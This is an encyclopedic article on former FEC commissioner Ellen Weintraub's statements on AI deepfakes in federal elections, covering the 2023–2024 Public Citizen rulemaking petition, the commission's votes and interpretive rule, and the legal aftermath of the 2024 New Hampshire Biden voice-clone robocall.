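# Ellen Weintraub's public statements on AI and deception in elections, 2023–2025

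## Ellen Weintraub, the Federal Election Commission and the record of statements on AI

Ellen L. Weintraub is an American lawyer who served from 2002 to February 2025 on the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers and enforces federal campaign finance law. In 2023 and 2024 the commission had to decide what to do about campaign deepfakes, which are realistic audio, images or video, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), that show people saying or doing things they did not say or do. Weintraub, a Democrat, held that federal agencies had some authority over such deceptive material and should use it. Her public statements on the subject are few and mostly short, and for some, little more than a title is available.

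Weintraub comes from New York, studied at Yale College and Harvard Law School, and worked as counsel to the House Ethics Committee and in the political law group of the firm Perkins Coie. The FEC's *Ellen L. Weintraub*, an official biography with a dated list of writings, adds that the Senate confirmed her unanimously. Most of the writings are about who pays for campaigns, and foreign money is a recurring concern. She also wrote about online persuasion well before she addressed AI. She argued in the Washington Post in 2017 that the law had to catch up with online threats to elections, and in 2019 that social media companies should stop microtargeting, or showing political advertisements to narrow groups selected by their personal data. In 2020 she co-wrote law review articles on foreign influence campaigns on social media and on Section 230, the statute that shields internet platforms from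 most liability for what their users post.

Weintraub was vice chair of the FEC in 2024, when she made most of her statements on AI. In December her colleagues elected her chair for 2025, but she held the post for only a few weeks. According to *Ellen Weintraub*, a short speaker biography from the University of Colorado Boulder, she received a letter on 6 February 2025 in which President Trump said he was removing her from the commission. Axios' *FEC chair says Trump has moved to fire her* reported that she posted a copy on X and replied that there was a legal way to replace commissioners and "this isn't it". Trevor Potter, a former FEC chair whom President George H. W. Bush had appointed, supported her, arguing that Congress had deliberately given the president no power to fire the people who regulate his campaigns.

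In June 2025 Weintraub became a senior fellow at End Citizens United, a group that campaigns against big money in politics and is named after the 2010 Supreme Court decision that freed corporations and unions to spend on elections. The group's announcement, *Jon Tester and Ellen Weintraub Join ECU to Lead Fight Against Corruption* (2025), includes a statement in which she discusses billionaire donors and the courts but not AI.

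### How the commission works

The FEC dates from 1975 and has six seats. The president nominates commissioners and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party, and any official action takes at least four votes. When the seats are full and split evenly, neither party can act without a vote from the other, and a three–three tie changes nothing. The FEC also needs at least four commissioners in office to make rules or decide enforcement cases, and it fell below that quorum in 2025.

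Much of what Weintraub did about AI consisted of statements and letters because neither the chair nor the vice chair can adopt a rule alone. A single commissioner can speak at a meeting, write a letter or publish a statement, but none of these binds the agency. In June 2024, Weintraub and the Republican chair, Sean Cooksey, wrote within three days of each other to the head of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone calls. Both used FEC letterhead, although the agency had taken no common position. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, discusses the two letters together. Cooksey objected that the FCC's planned rules on AI in political advertisements would intrude on the FEC's jurisdiction, while Weintraub welcomed the plan.

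The FEC oversees the financing of campaigns for the House, the Senate, the presidency and the vice presidency. This includes campaign advertising, because federal law requires many political advertisements to carry a notice of who paid for them, and requires candidates to state in their own radio and television spots that they approve the message. The FEC does not oversee races for governor or mayor, and it does not run elections. State and local officials register voters, print ballots and count them, with support from a different federal body, the Election Assistance Commission. A fake recording of a Senate candidate may therefore concern the FEC, but a false notice about polling hours is mostly a matter for other bodies if no candidate or party is behind it.

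### What 52 U.S.C. § 30124 forbids

Federal campaign finance law had no provision written for AI when the debate began, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Federal Election Campaigns* noted in August 2023. The argument at the FEC was about an older section of the Federal Election Campaign Act, 52 U.S.C. § 30124, which bans fraudulent misrepresentation and has two parts that apply to different people.

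The first part bars candidates for federal office and their employees and agents from fraudulently passing themselves off as speaking, writing or acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. A Senate campaign would break this rule if it printed an offensive leaflet on its rival's letterhead and mailed it to voters, because it would be posing as the rival in a way that damages the rival. The first part does not cover an independent group with no tie to the campaign that mails the same leaflet, even if the leaflet does great harm.

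The second part applies to everyone and prohibits posing as acting for a candidate or party in order to solicit contributions. A stranger who sets up a website in a candidate's name and keeps the donations violates it, even if they are no one's agent. The violation depends on the purpose of raising money and doesn't require proof that the candidate's standing suffered.

Summaries of the section tend to blur its meaning, which matters for AI. The Congressional Research Service paraphrased the first part as a ban on "fraudulently misrepresenting another candidate", which on a quick reading could cover any damaging lie about an opponent. The FEC's own summary, in *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), has the candidate or agent "purporting to speak, write or act for" someone else, which is closer to impersonation. A deepfake that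 makes a rival appear to say something they never said is a falsehood about the rival and, arguably, also a way of speaking as the rival. The dispute over an FEC rule was largely about which description fits.

Violations of the Act carry civil penalties, and knowing and willful violations can also be crimes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the general maximum sentence is five years in prison if the contributions or spending involved total $25,000 or more in a year, and one year if they total at least $2,000 but less than $25,000.

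### Rulemaking and interpretive rules

An outside group can petition the FEC to begin a rulemaking, the process by which an agency adopts binding rules. The commission first asks the public whether it should proceed. If commissioners vote to go ahead, the agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments on the wording and adopts a final text. In July 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, petitioned for a rule applying the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to deliberately deceptive AI content. The commission took public comment on the petition, but on 19 September 2024 it declined to begin a rulemaking.

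The Commission adopted an interpretive rule instead. Despite its name, an interpretive rule only publishes an agency's reading of existing law and adds no new binding duty. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* classes it as guidance that does not bind the people the agency regulates. *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, from the AAPC, the trade association for political consultants, quotes the draft's description of itself as the "general course of action that the Commission intends to follow". The Commission's interpretation was that § 30124 applies whatever technology the deceiver uses, whether AI or a forged signature.

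FEC (2024), the agency's press release for that day, records that commissioners at the same meeting also approved a rule of the other kind, a final rule on the use of campaign funds for the security of candidates, their families and their staff. That rule amended the FEC's regulations, so a campaign that ignores it has broken a regulation. The statute that applied to deepfakes stayed the same, and the commission would still have to decide in each case whether a campaign's use of one met the terms of § 30124.

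A full rulemaking would also have had limits, because an agency can interpret a statute but cannot extend it to people Congress left out. The Regulatory Review reports that even supporters of the petition accepted that the statute's language on misrepresentation covers candidates and their agents but not political action committees, the independent groups that raise and spend money on elections. The rulemaking Weintraub called for would therefore have been stronger than the interpretive rule but much narrower than a ban on political deepfakes.

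### The dated record

These are the dated items for 2023 to 2025, with the form in which each is available.

| Date | Kind of statement | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2023 | Remarks at an FEC meeting | No prepared text on the official list |
| 10 August 2023 | Remarks at an FEC meeting | No prepared text on the official list |
| 6 June 2024 | Letter to the FCC chairwoman | Full text |
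| 8 August 2024 (publication) | Comment to the news site Axios | Quotation in a news report |
| 4 September 2024 | Keynote at Georgetown University | Title, and a brief report by the host |
| 11 September 2024 | Testimony for a forum at the Capitol | Title, and brief press coverage |
| 19 September 2024 | Formal statement on the Public Citizen petition | Title, and a summary by The Regulatory Review |

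On 22 June 2023, the commission discussed whether to seek public comment on a first petition about AI in campaign advertisements (FEC, 2023), but did not approve doing so. On 10 August, it agreed to seek comment on a similar petition that Public Citizen had filed in July. Weintraub's contributions to both meetings were spoken, so the sources for her words are accounts or recordings of the meetings.

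Weintraub's letter of 6 June 2024 is the most reliable item in the record because she makes her argument there in her own words, over about a page. In it, Weintraub (2024) supported the FCC's plan for notices on AI-generated political advertising and said that both agencies should make rules, each within its own jurisdiction. In August, while Cooksey was preparing a vote against an FEC rulemaking, Axios (2024) quoted two sentences from Weintraub in support of one.

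Much less is available on the keynote. The official list gives its title as "Election Resilience", and the event notice, McCourt School of Public Policy's *Safeguarding Democracy*, dates it to 4 September. The host's later write-up, McCourt School of Public Policy's *Election experts convene to evaluate threats and opportunities to improve U.S. elections*, describes the speech in one sentence, about the importance of strengthening election systems. The day's programme included AI as a possible spreader of misinformation, but the write-up attributes no remark about it to Weintraub, so it is unclear how much the keynote dealt with AI.

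The item of 11 September, which the official list files under testimony, was a roundtable, not a congressional hearing. Representative Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on the Committee on House Administration, convened it, and Radio & Television Business Report's *A Congressional Chat On AI To Include FEC, FCC Leaders* stressed beforehand that he did not plan a hearing. The other listed participants included the FCC chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, and the law professor Spencer Overton. Miller (2024), in *US officials push for transparency rules for AI-generated political ads*, reported the roundtable's message that transparency requirements should be the first step, but credited it to Democratic officials of the FEC and FCC together, so it is hard to tell how much of it was Weintraub's own emphasis.

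Weintraub's only formal statement on the FEC's handling of AI is dated 19 September 2024, the day the commission turned the petition down. The Regulatory Review summarises it in two sentences, quoting almost none of it. The summary establishes her main positions but is too short to show how she argued for them. Two other Democratic commissioners, Dara Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard, published a joint statement on the interpretive rule the same day. Weintraub did not sign it, so its reasoning should not count as hers.

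The table has no op-eds because Weintraub's official page lists none on AI for these years. The newest op-ed there, on the failure of Watergate-era campaign finance laws, appeared in the Washington Post on 20 June 2022, more than a year before the Public Citizen petition. The lack of op-eds on AI is a little surprising, since she had readily written for newspapers about microtargeting and foreign money.

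The page omits the comment to Axios, however, so it may omit other remarks to the press. It includes three broadcast interviews from the period, in October 2023, October 2024 and January 2025. Their titles are about money, but AI could have come up in any of them. The list stops in January 2025, shortly before Weintraub's removal. Searches for anything later have found no article, interview or social media post in which Weintraub discusses AI, though one may exist.

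## Which AI deceptions were at issue, and which laws reached them

Three AI deceptions from 2023 and 2024 suggest how much the FEC could have done under existing law. The best documented is a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden just before the New Hampshire primary of January 2024. In 2023, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign shared images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the former head of the federal infectious disease institute, and in July 2024, Elon Musk posted an altered video of Kamala Harris.

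These cases are context for Weintraub's position, but she is not known to have cited any of them. In her June 2024 letter she wrote about AI in general terms and named no case. The Regulatory Review reports that her September statement expressed alarm at the spread of deepfakes, but attributes no example to her. Her remarks at the two FEC meetings in 2023 predate the robocall and the Harris video. She may have mentioned one of the cases in her keynote or her testimony, but no text of either is available.

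### The New Hampshire robocall

Steve Kramer, a political consultant with decades of campaign experience, commissioned the call. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined him, bases its account of the scheme on emails, text messages, company records and an interview with Kramer. On Friday 19 January he asked Voice Broadcasting, a robocall company, to send out a call on Sunday night. On Saturday morning he emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, an acquaintance who knew AI tools and worked as a street magician in New Orleans. Carpenter cloned Biden's voice with ElevenLabs software and sent back two recordings just over an hour later. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 on Kramer's behalf.

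Kramer also spoofed the caller ID, making his calls display a false number. He wanted a local number because people are more likely to answer one, and he used Kathy Sullivan's mobile number without her knowledge. Fortune (2024) identified Sullivan as a former chair of the state Democratic Party. She was treasurer of a political committee that was asking Democrats to write in Biden, who had not put his name on the New Hampshire ballot. Kramer told investigators that he had found her details in the committee's filings on the FEC's website.

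The calls went out on Sunday evening, two days before the primary, to a list of likely Democratic voters. The cloned voice used Biden's catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told listeners to "save your vote for the November election", which falsely implied that voting in the primary would keep them from voting in the general election. Voice Broadcasting added a last line, in a different voice, that gave Sullivan's number for anyone who wanted to be taken off the list. By 7:12 p.m. the company had placed 9,581 calls. Sullivan had begun getting calls about an hour earlier, and when she returned one, a woman told her that President Biden had called. Sullivan reported the calls to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

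Kramer said he had meant to warn the country. In an interview with Ramer (2024) for the Associated Press report *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden*, he said that slow regulation had frustrated him and that he had picked the eve of the primary because people would be paying attention. He estimated that he had spent about $500 in total and that the resulting media coverage was worth $5 million.

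Kramer's behaviour at the time only partly fits this account. On the Monday he sent Carpenter a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh", and he took responsibility only after Carpenter had gone to NBC News a month later. He said he had planned to stay quiet until after the South Carolina primary. Even if his motive was sincere, the warning would work only if the call first deceived the people who answered it, and the FCC treated that deception as deliberate.

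### The FCC's ruling and fines

The FCC responded first with a ruling on AI voices in general. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law against junk calls, restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC's *Declaratory Ruling* (2024), released on 8 February, confirmed that this includes AI-generated voices. Such calls remain legal under the same restrictions as other artificial-voice calls, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), though many headlines called the ruling a ban. The main restriction on calls to home lines is that the person called must have agreed beforehand, unless an exemption applies.

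The FCC fined Kramer under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids knowingly transmitting misleading caller ID with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Inside Global Tech (2024) noted that the commission did not accuse Kramer or the telephone company of breaking the 1991 law. Kramer chose Sullivan's number deliberately, and the FCC found that he intended to cheat voters of their vote and to burden Sullivan with pointless calls. It did not have to prove that any voter believed the message. The violation also did not depend on the content of the call, so a human mimic using the same false number would have broken the same law.

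The FCC calculated the $6 million penalty from a sample of 3,000 calls it had checked. It set a base penalty of $1,000 per call, then doubled it because the conduct was intentional, egregious and harmful. It adopted the order on 26 September 2024, a week after the FEC declined to begin a rulemaking. Commissioner Nathan Simington dissented. Kramer never filed a response and later told the Associated Press that he would not pay.

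Lingo Telecom, which put the calls onto the network, settled for $1 million, half of what the FCC had first proposed. The FCC's *Order* (2024) approving the settlement also required Lingo to follow a compliance plan. American phone companies rate each call to show how far they vouch for the caller's number. Lingo gave Kramer's calls the highest rating, which made other companies less likely to spot the spoofing, according to the FCC's announcement of the proposed fines (FCC, 2024). Lingo had denied any part in producing the calls and accused the FCC of trying to impose new rules retroactively.

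### The prosecution and the civil suit

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer under its own election laws. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) announced an indictment on 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, with one of each for each of 13 residents who had received the call. Voter suppression is knowingly trying to deter someone from voting on deceptive or misleading grounds, and impersonating a candidate is falsely representing oneself as a candidate in a telephone call. Neither statute mentions AI or requires the caller to work for a campaign.

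On 13 June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all eleven voter suppression counts and all eleven impersonation counts, as NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported. He had admitted to organising the calls. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) describes his defence, which was that the laws did not apply. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its early place in the calendar and had not sanctioned the January vote, so Kramer called it a meaningless straw poll outside the voter suppression law. On the impersonation charges, the defence argued that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. The acquittal doesn't reveal which of these arguments persuaded the jurors, but all of them concerned the primary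 or the wording of the message, not the use of AI.

Kramer did lose a civil suit, brought by the League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters who had received the call. They also sued the companies involved, which settled. Kramer never appeared in court, and in October 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) advised the district judge to hold him liable under the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state laws on political calls. It proposed $7,500 for each voter: $500 under the telephone law and $2,000 under the state laws, all tripled because he had acted knowingly. According to the League of Women Voters, the judge then entered judgment against him on all four claims and barred him from running similar robocalls anywhere in the country.

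The League called the ruling a critical precedent, which is probably too strong. Because Kramer defaulted, the court treated the factual claims against him as conceded, and no one argued his side. The recommendation also assumed, without deciding, that private parties may sue under the relevant section of the Voting Rights Act, which other courts disagree on. A defendant who contested the case might do better. Kramer's acquittal did not block the civil claims, which require a lower standard of proof.

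### The robocall under § 30124

Federal campaign finance law would probably not have reached the call. Kramer was not a candidate, so the first part of § 30124, on posing as another candidate, could apply to him only as a campaign's employee or agent. He had worked under contract for the campaign of Representative Dean Phillips of Minnesota, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, to help get Phillips on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. If the campaign had ordered the robocall, Kramer would have had a hard time denying that he acted as its agent. But Kramer said that the campaign had no idea what he was doing, the campaign denied any involvement, and the FCC treated the scheme as his own.

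The call fits the rest of the statute's first part well. The recording purported to be Biden speaking to Democratic voters, and it urged them to stay at home when he needed them to write in his name. This was plainly impersonation, even on the narrow reading of the statute that the Republican National Committee (RNC) urged on the FEC. The first part did not reach the call because Kramer was outside any campaign.

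The second part, on fundraising, did not apply either, because the cloned voice asked for "your help in electing Democrats" rather than a contribution. The kind of rule Public Citizen wanted could only have interpreted the statute, so it would not have made either part apply.

Telephone law applied more easily because it covers any caller, regardless of their tie to a campaign. A violation depends on the number displayed or the kind of voice used, so the FCC did not have to decide whether a deepfake of a candidate amounts to speaking for that candidate. Investigators could also trace the calls from Lingo through two other companies to Kramer. But these laws apply only to the telephone network. In a statement attached to the order, the FCC chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, criticised the DeSantis campaign's altered images of Trump, then explained that the New Hampshire case was different because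 it "involved a phone call".

### The Trump–Fauci images and the Harris video

The DeSantis images raised almost the opposite legal problem from the robocall. A candidate's campaign distributed them, so § 30124 clearly bound the people responsible, but it was unclear whether the statute forbade what they had done. According to The Regulatory Review, Public Citizen cited the images to show that federal candidates were already spreading deepfakes and that even a rule limited to candidates would be worthwhile. In its view, a fake that deliberately shows a rival doing something the rival never did is a fraudulent misrepresentation. The RNC answered that the statute forbids impersonation, not deception in general. On this reading, the DeSantis campaign had broken no law because it had neither posed as Trump nor claimed to act for his campaign.

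The statute's wording, about "speaking or writing or otherwise acting for" someone else, favors the RNC in this example. A still picture of a hug contains no words from Trump, and a viewer has little reason to think that Trump issued it. A cloned recording of Trump praising Fauci would be a harder case for the RNC, because the campaign would be falsely attributing speech to him. On the question of damage, the Institute for Free Speech, a group that opposes many limits on political speech, objected that only someone who knew the political context could tell that the hug was meant to hurt Trump.

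The Harris video raises the same problem as the robocall. Musk was not a candidate, so the first part of § 30124 could apply only if he or the video's maker had acted as a campaign's agent. The second part would apply only if someone had used the video to raise money while posing as Harris's campaign. The robocall and caller ID laws did not cover social media posts. That left the rules of the site itself, which Musk owned. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, apparently had this video in mind when he cited Musk's "recent posting of a political deepfake" as a reason not to trust platforms to regulate themselves.

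Public Citizen's petition also cited a deepfake in which Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, seemed indifferent to police killings. This example was even further from the FEC's reach because the race was local.

### How much harm the robocall did

No one has shown that the New Hampshire call changed the result. Kramer denied that it had lowered turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, but Biden could have lost some votes and still won easily. The three voters who sued had all recognised the call as a fake and voted, but people who sue over a fake call are unlikely to be typical of those who received it. The woman who told Sullivan that Biden had called may well have believed the call was real. The FCC did not need to estimate how many people stayed at home, because Kramer's intent was enough for the fine.

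Some of the harm is easier to establish. Sullivan spent that evening and all the next day correcting the message for as many people as she could, and the League diverted staff and money to telling voters they could vote in both elections.

The scheme's low cost and speed are the more worrying part of the case. By Kramer's own figures, it cost about five cents a call, and a magician made the cloned voice in little more than an hour. Kramer also told investigators that using a known politician's cloned voice produces a "tremendous jump" in responses to telephone polls, though this is a consultant's claim, not a measurement.

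A single robocall is weak evidence of how much AI deception affected elections. Even Weissman, who was pressing for a rule, said before the FEC's vote that political deepfakes were only "starting to surface in the United States". The argument for acting in 2024 therefore rested less on damage already done than on how cheaply someone else could repeat what Kramer did.

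## The case for an FEC rule, and the case against it

### What Public Citizen asked for

Public Citizen petitioned the FEC twice in 2023. The first petition, submitted in May, failed partly because it did not name the regulation to be amended. The second, *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023), dated 13 July, asked the commission to amend 11 C.F.R. § 110.16(a), which repeats the statutory ban on posing as a rival candidate. Under the amended text, the ban would apply when a candidate or a candidate's agent misrepresented an opponent through deliberately false AI-generated content. A campaign could avoid liability by stating clearly in the communication that AI had generated the content and that the events were not real.

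Public Citizen argued that a campaign that fakes an opponent's speech is speaking "for" that opponent, because listeners believe the opponent is the speaker. It worried most about a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe or saying something offensive, released too close to the election for voters to find out it was false.

The request did not cover parody, which involves no fraud, or ordinary uses of AI in campaigning. To show that the FEC had authority, Public Citizen attached a 2018 policy statement by Lee Goodman, a former commissioner. This was risky because Goodman wanted the commission to read the ban narrowly, and argued that a proper notice of who paid for a message usually rules out misrepresentation. Cooksey later cited the same statement against the petition.

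### From deadlock to public comment

On 22 June 2023 the commissioners split 3–3 on whether to invite comments on the first petition, with the Republicans opposed. Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023) quotes Republican Allen Dickerson as saying the FEC could police only the two kinds of impersonation that § 30124 describes. He supported asking Congress for more power. Dara Lindenbaum, the Democratic chair that year, was also "skeptical" that the FEC had jurisdiction, but she voted to take comments because they might help the commission or Congress.

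Weintraub also voted to seek public comment, though Roll Call did not quote her that day. The tie made support for a rule look stronger than it was, because at least one of the three commissioners who voted in favour doubted that the FEC could make one.

The corrected petition came up on 10 August, and this time the FEC voted 6–0 to seek comments. Weintraub called the topic timely and important. According to Roll Call's *Effort to regulate 'deepfake' political ads moves forward* (2023), she said she did not pretend that the FEC could solve every problem people had with AI, "but it is possible that we can solve some of them". That modest claim suits the statute, which mostly binds candidates and their agents.

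Dickerson agreed that the new petition met the formal requirements but still doubted the FEC's authority. He also said there was "absolutely nothing special about deepfakes". Roll Call quoted him as adding that a doctored document or an airbrushed photograph, if meant to deceive, "would already violate our statute". This seems inconsistent with his narrow account of the law in June. He may have been describing what Public Citizen's theory would imply, but Roll Call's report does not make this clear.

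More than 2,000 comments followed. In one, 52 members of Congress asked the FEC to apply the ban to AI-generated advertisements and to require disclaimers on them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### The votes of 19 September 2024

The agenda in FEC's *September 19, 2024 open meeting* (2024) lists two rival drafts for disposing of the petition. The three Republicans, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trey Trainor, proposed Draft A in August. Dickerson, Trainor and two Democrats, Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard, proposed Draft B on 10 September and also sponsored the interpretive rule.

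Two lawyers writing for the AAPC reported that the FEC first "refused" a rulemaking by 3–1 with two abstentions, then approved the notice closing the petition and the interpretive rule, each by 5–1. The first vote cannot have settled anything, because only three commissioners voted in favour. Judging by the numbers and the agenda, it was probably a vote on Draft A, with the three Republicans in favour, Weintraub against and the other two Democrats abstaining.

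Weintraub's other two votes are clearer. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) reports that she was the only commissioner to vote against the notice that the statute applies to AI. She must also have been the one commissioner who voted against closing the petition, since four of the others had sponsored Draft B and Cooksey wrote that he supported the outcome.

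| Date | Motion | Tally | Weintraub's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2023 | Seek comments on the first petition | 3–3 (failed) | For |
| 10 August 2023 | Seek comments on the second petition | 6–0 | For |
| 19 September 2024 | Probably Draft A, the Republicans' version | 3–1, two abstentions | Probably against |
| 19 September 2024 | Close the petition without a rulemaking | 5–1 | Against |
| 19 September 2024 | Adopt the interpretive rule | 5–1 | Against |

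### Weintraub's statement

In her statement that day, Weintraub voiced alarm at deepfakes and argued that the FEC could have had a rule in place before the November election if it had reacted sooner, according to the summary in The Regulatory Review. She accepted that the statute limited what the agency could do, but said a rule within those limits could still have answered questions that would come up in enforcement: how to identify fraudulent misrepresentation, what difference a disclaimer makes, and whether a deepfake must be "deliberately deceptive" to break the law.

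Weintraub was probably right that the FEC had enough time to make a rule before the 2024 election. The comment period ended in mid-October 2023, more than a year before the election, and the commission then took eleven months to decide. While the petition was pending, Public Citizen warned that Cooksey's schedule made a rule before the election unlikely. But moving faster would not have produced the fourth vote a rule needed. The Republican commissioners were opposed, Lindenbaum had doubted the FEC's jurisdiction from the start, and the Congressional Research Service inferred from the September discussion that a majority thought the agency lacked authority for broader rules.

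Her three questions concerned real gaps. The interpretive rule confirms that AI can be used for fraudulent misrepresentation, but The Regulatory Review points out that the rule does not specify whether a deepfake of a candidate's words or actions counts as fraudulent misrepresentation, which is what Public Citizen had asked.

The question about disclaimers matters just as much. An advertisement might use a cloned voice to have a senator confess to a crime, then end with a clear notice that the challenger's campaign paid for it. Under Goodman's approach, this would presumably not be misrepresentation, because the notice identifies the source. The campaign would still be liable under Public Citizen's proposal, because the advertisement does not disclose that the confession is fake.

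The hard case for deliberate deception is a campaign that shares a fake it believes is genuine. Public Citizen's wording would not cover that campaign. Weintraub evidently considered the point open, but the summary does not include her answer to it or to the other two questions.

### Did the statute give the FEC authority?

Cooksey made the fullest case against a rule. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition* argues that the FEC may make only rules that are necessary to carry out the Act. Like the Republican National Committee, Cooksey read the Act as banning impersonation, not lying in general. In his view, a video that shows an opponent doing something they never did is closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts.

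He had precedents. In 1993 the commission found no violation in a satirical mailer that attributed invented statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer named its real source. In 2014 it cleared a website that attacked a California candidate, because nothing on the site suggested the candidate was behind it. A federal court in Texas also held in 2019 that the statute covers only misrepresentation of campaign authority, not fraudulent misrepresentation in general.

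Weintraub and three colleagues explained one of the precedents in a 2004 statement. In 2000 the campaign of Matta Tuchman, a Republican House candidate, mailed a letter criticising her Democratic opponent under the letterhead and return address of the Orange County Democrats. The only sign of its true origin was very small print on the back flap of the envelope. The commission found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law. Cooksey cites the case for the principle that the FEC acts only when a campaign clearly intends to mislead people about who sent the message. The case also shows that a disclaimer does not always protect the sender, which supports Weintraub's point that the commission needed to say which disclaimers do.

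These cases favour Cooksey where a fake appears in an advertisement with an honest notice of who paid for it. They help him less where a campaign anonymously leaks a fake recording. Listeners would believe they were hearing the opponent but might not think the opponent had released the recording. Whether this amounts to speaking "for" the opponent depends on whether the statute is about who seems to say the words, as Public Citizen argued, or who seems to send the message, as Cooksey argued. The FEC could reasonably have used a rulemaking to choose between these readings, although a court might have rejected the broader one.

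Dickerson's position that Congress should act first is appealing because only Congress can extend the law to independent groups, and a new statute would end the dispute over the existing one. Cooksey added that the bills then before Congress were evidence that the FEC did not already have the power. That inference is fairly weak, because at least two of those bills would have applied to any person who distributed deceptive AI content, whereas the petition concerned candidates and their agents. Congress could want the wider ban whether or not the FEC already had authority for the narrower one.

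### Expertise and case-by-case decisions

Cooksey argued that the FEC should not make a rule even if it had the authority. He said the agency had no technical expertise in AI and had not yet handled an enforcement matter or advisory opinion involving it. Campaigns had rarely used the technology, so there was little evidence to base a rule on, and a bad rule would burden campaigns with few resources the most. He also noted that faked images were not new. In 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated a composite photograph that appeared to show Senator Millard Tydings, who lost his seat that year, talking with a former leader of the American Communist Party.

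The lack of evidence is a fair reason for caution. Weissman disagreed. In Public Citizen's *FEC Should Reverse Dangerous Decision To Not Regulate Deepfakes*, he called it "preposterous" to wait for the fraud to happen and study its consequences before trying to prevent it. The argument about expertise is less convincing. If AI is just another way of doctoring a photograph, as Cooksey said, the commission doesn't need to understand the software to decide whether a faked confession misrepresents a candidate. It would need technical help to prove that a recording was fake, but it would need the same help in an individual case.

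In *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the notice closing the petition, the FEC committed to applying § 30124 to specific technologies "on a case-by-case basis". This lets an agency learn from real facts before it generalises. But it gives campaigns little guidance in advance, and a decision made after the election cannot undo the deception. Weintraub's list of questions is best read as an objection to this approach, because she wanted the FEC to answer them before complaints arrived.

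### Free speech

Courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to laws that restrict political speech because of its content. Cooksey expected a rule against deceptive AI advertising to fail that test because less restrictive options exist, and he cited a Supreme Court passage that gives disclosure as an example. He added that AI lets people without studios or professional staff make good campaign material cheaply, so a heavy-handed rule would burden them the most.

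The petition's proposal resembled a disclosure rule, since a campaign could have used any fake it prominently labeled as AI-generated and fictitious. Two advocacy groups, the Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy, told the FEC that a rule against fraudulent communications would strengthen First Amendment values.

Parody is the harder problem. According to The Regulatory Review, the Institute for Free Speech warned that the line between parody and misrepresentation is difficult to draw, and that speakers unsure where it falls might keep quiet. An exemption for parody doesn't remove that risk, because someone has to decide what counts as parody.

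Deciding each case separately does not remove the uncertainty either. Goodman's statement quotes *Citizens United*, in which the Supreme Court refused to adopt a reading of the law that requires "intricate case-by-case determinations" about whether political speech is banned. People who fear that vague law will silence speakers therefore have a reason to want clear rules, and answers to Weintraub's questions would have provided some. That argument would not persuade someone who thinks, as Cooksey did, that the FEC should stay out of the matter altogether.

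### The Democrats who chose the interpretive rule

Weintraub's disagreement with her own party's commissioners was partly about how much the interpretive rule achieved. Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024) wrote in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* that it confirmed existing law was already "technology neutral" and gave campaigns "sought-after clarity" shortly before the election. They called it a small piece of the puzzle and hoped Congress would pass something more comprehensive. More than a dozen states had already enacted laws on AI in campaign advertisements that year. The two commissioners also doubted that regulation could do everything, since a foreign government intent on interference is unlikely to obey a disclaimer rule.

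The two were right that the compromise drew support from both parties, which few FEC decisions on a contested subject could have done without concessions. But it mostly clarified a point no one disputed. Dickerson had said in August 2023 that the method of a fraud should not matter. In the sponsors' draft, *Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. 30124* (Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues, 2024), the legal question is whether someone fraudulently presents themselves as acting for another candidate or party. That repeats the statute, and the draft adds that the interpretation does not bind even the commission.

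In *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, Public Citizen accused the FEC of preparing to "punt". Weintraub may have voted against the interpretive rule for similar reasons, but the FEC listed her statement under the decision to close the petition, and the published summary does not separately explain her vote on the rule.

### The loss of the quorum

The case-by-case approach soon ran into a practical problem when the FEC lost its quorum in April 2025, after Weintraub's removal and the resignations of two Republican commissioners. Trainor resigned about five months later to run for Congress. Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that only Lindenbaum and Broussard remained. The staff kept publishing campaign finance reports, but CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) described the FEC as unable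 to enforce the law just before the midterm elections.

The FEC could not have enforced a binding rule either, but a rule would at least have made clear to campaigns what the law required. Under the 2024 approach, the commission was to decide case by case how § 30124 applied to deepfakes, which it could no longer do.

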